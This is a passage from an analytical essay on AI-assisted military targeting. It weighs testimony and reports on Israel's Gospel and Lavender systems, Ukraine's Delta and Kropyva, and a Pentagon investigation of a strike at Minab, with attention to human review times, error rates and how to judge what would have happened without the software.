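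On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of Congress, held a hearing on military AI and human rights in general, which did not settle these questions. Oliverio (2026) reports the testimony in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control, because the person using it may lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that a faster kill chain makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised judgment.

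Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked whether investigators can audit a system's decisions. He pointed out that small changes in the input to statistical software can produce very different outputs, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. Rerunning the system might therefore prove very little, so investigators at Minab would need the original data and answers.

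The Straits Times reported in October that Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. Officials said it had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that period would not start while the Pentagon still called the investigation unfinished.

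### Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to produce possible targets. Airwars reports that Gospel produced them so fast that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Lavender at one stage listed 37,000 potential targets based on apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

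Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They say Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted, which they treat as part of Israel's rules of engagement. They cite a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin.

In the first account, the important decision is a tired analyst's approval of a name without checking it, while in the second it is a commander's earlier decision about how much evidence is enough. Both could be true of the same strike. If commanders had accepted an evidence threshold at which one name in 20 was wrong, a list of 37,000 would have contained 1,850 wrong names before any analyst looked at it.

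The source's words give some support to the second account. Airwars quotes the source as handling "dozens" of targets a day. Fifty targets would take about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, and a little over four hours at five minutes each. The number of names alone did not make a 20-second review unavoidable, so superiors could have required a longer one, although the source may have had many other duties.

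This is still one person's description, perhaps of one unit during one phase of the war. A reviewer would need the review times for many targets, the confidence level in force on each date and later evidence of who those targets were. Airwars notes that Israel has never officially admitted killing civilians in AI-assisted strikes, so there is no official list of errors to compare with the approvals. The 37,000 figure is a count of names and doesn't show how many were correct.

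### Delta and Kropyva

Ukraine's systems are closer to the kind of advisor a gun battery would use. Kahn and colleagues name Delta, Kropyva and GisArta as software that combines battlefield sensor data, lets soldiers search it and provides algorithmic recommendations. Soldiers use Delta and Kropyva near the front, where the person who sees a target and the person who fires at it may be a few kilometres apart.

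Mysyshyn told the September hearing that AI in Ukraine had shortened decisions from hours to minutes. That can have military value, because a gun that fires after five minutes may hit a launcher that leaves after ten. But Ukraine was also acquiring more drones and its crews were gaining experience, and both would have shortened decisions regardless of the software. Neither Mysyshyn's statement nor the description by Kahn and colleagues includes an error rate.

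Ukrainian commanders could probably learn more by recording the time from the first report to the first shell, whether the target was still there and how many shells a crew needed. They could then compare the hours when the software works with those when jamming cuts the link and crews have to fall back on radio and paper maps. Jamming is likely to be heaviest during hard fighting, though, so the crews without software would also have the more difficult targets. Outages for planned maintenance at quiet times would give a fairer comparison. Ukraine has a good reason not to publish the results, since they would show Russia how quickly it has to move a launcher.

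### What would have happened without the software

No army in these cases fought the same campaign both with and without the software, and it isn't obvious how a campaign without it would have gone. Without Maven, US forces in Iran might have struck the same targets more slowly, struck fewer of them, or relied even more on old lists.

Judging an advisor by the share of strikes that harm civilians can give the opposite verdict from judging it by the number that do. Suppose an army with an advisor carries out 1,000 strikes and 2% of them harm civilians, while without it the army would have carried out 400 strikes and 3% would have harmed civilians. Strikes are safer on average with the advisor, but the number of harmful strikes rises from 12 to 20. Whether the extra 600 strikes were worth it depends on what they achieved, such as stopping missiles that would have killed people elsewhere. No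 published total for Somalia, Gaza or Iran is enough to settle that question.

Of these cases, Barisha gives the clearest evidence of what would have happened without the advisor, because human observers had reportedly missed the vehicle. But someone might still have spotted it a minute later and made the same decision, or looked at it for longer and left it alone.

The Pentagon could try to reconstruct what would have happened at Minab without the software. It could hide the place names in the original target file, mix it with 50 others, and give the files to teams of analysts, with only half the teams using the software. If almost every team missed the school, the old data would look like the main problem. If the teams without the software usually found it, reliance on the software would look more important. The analysts would not be preparing for the opening day of a war with a thousand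 other targets to check, so the exercise could show what careful people might have found, but not what the original staff would have done without the software.
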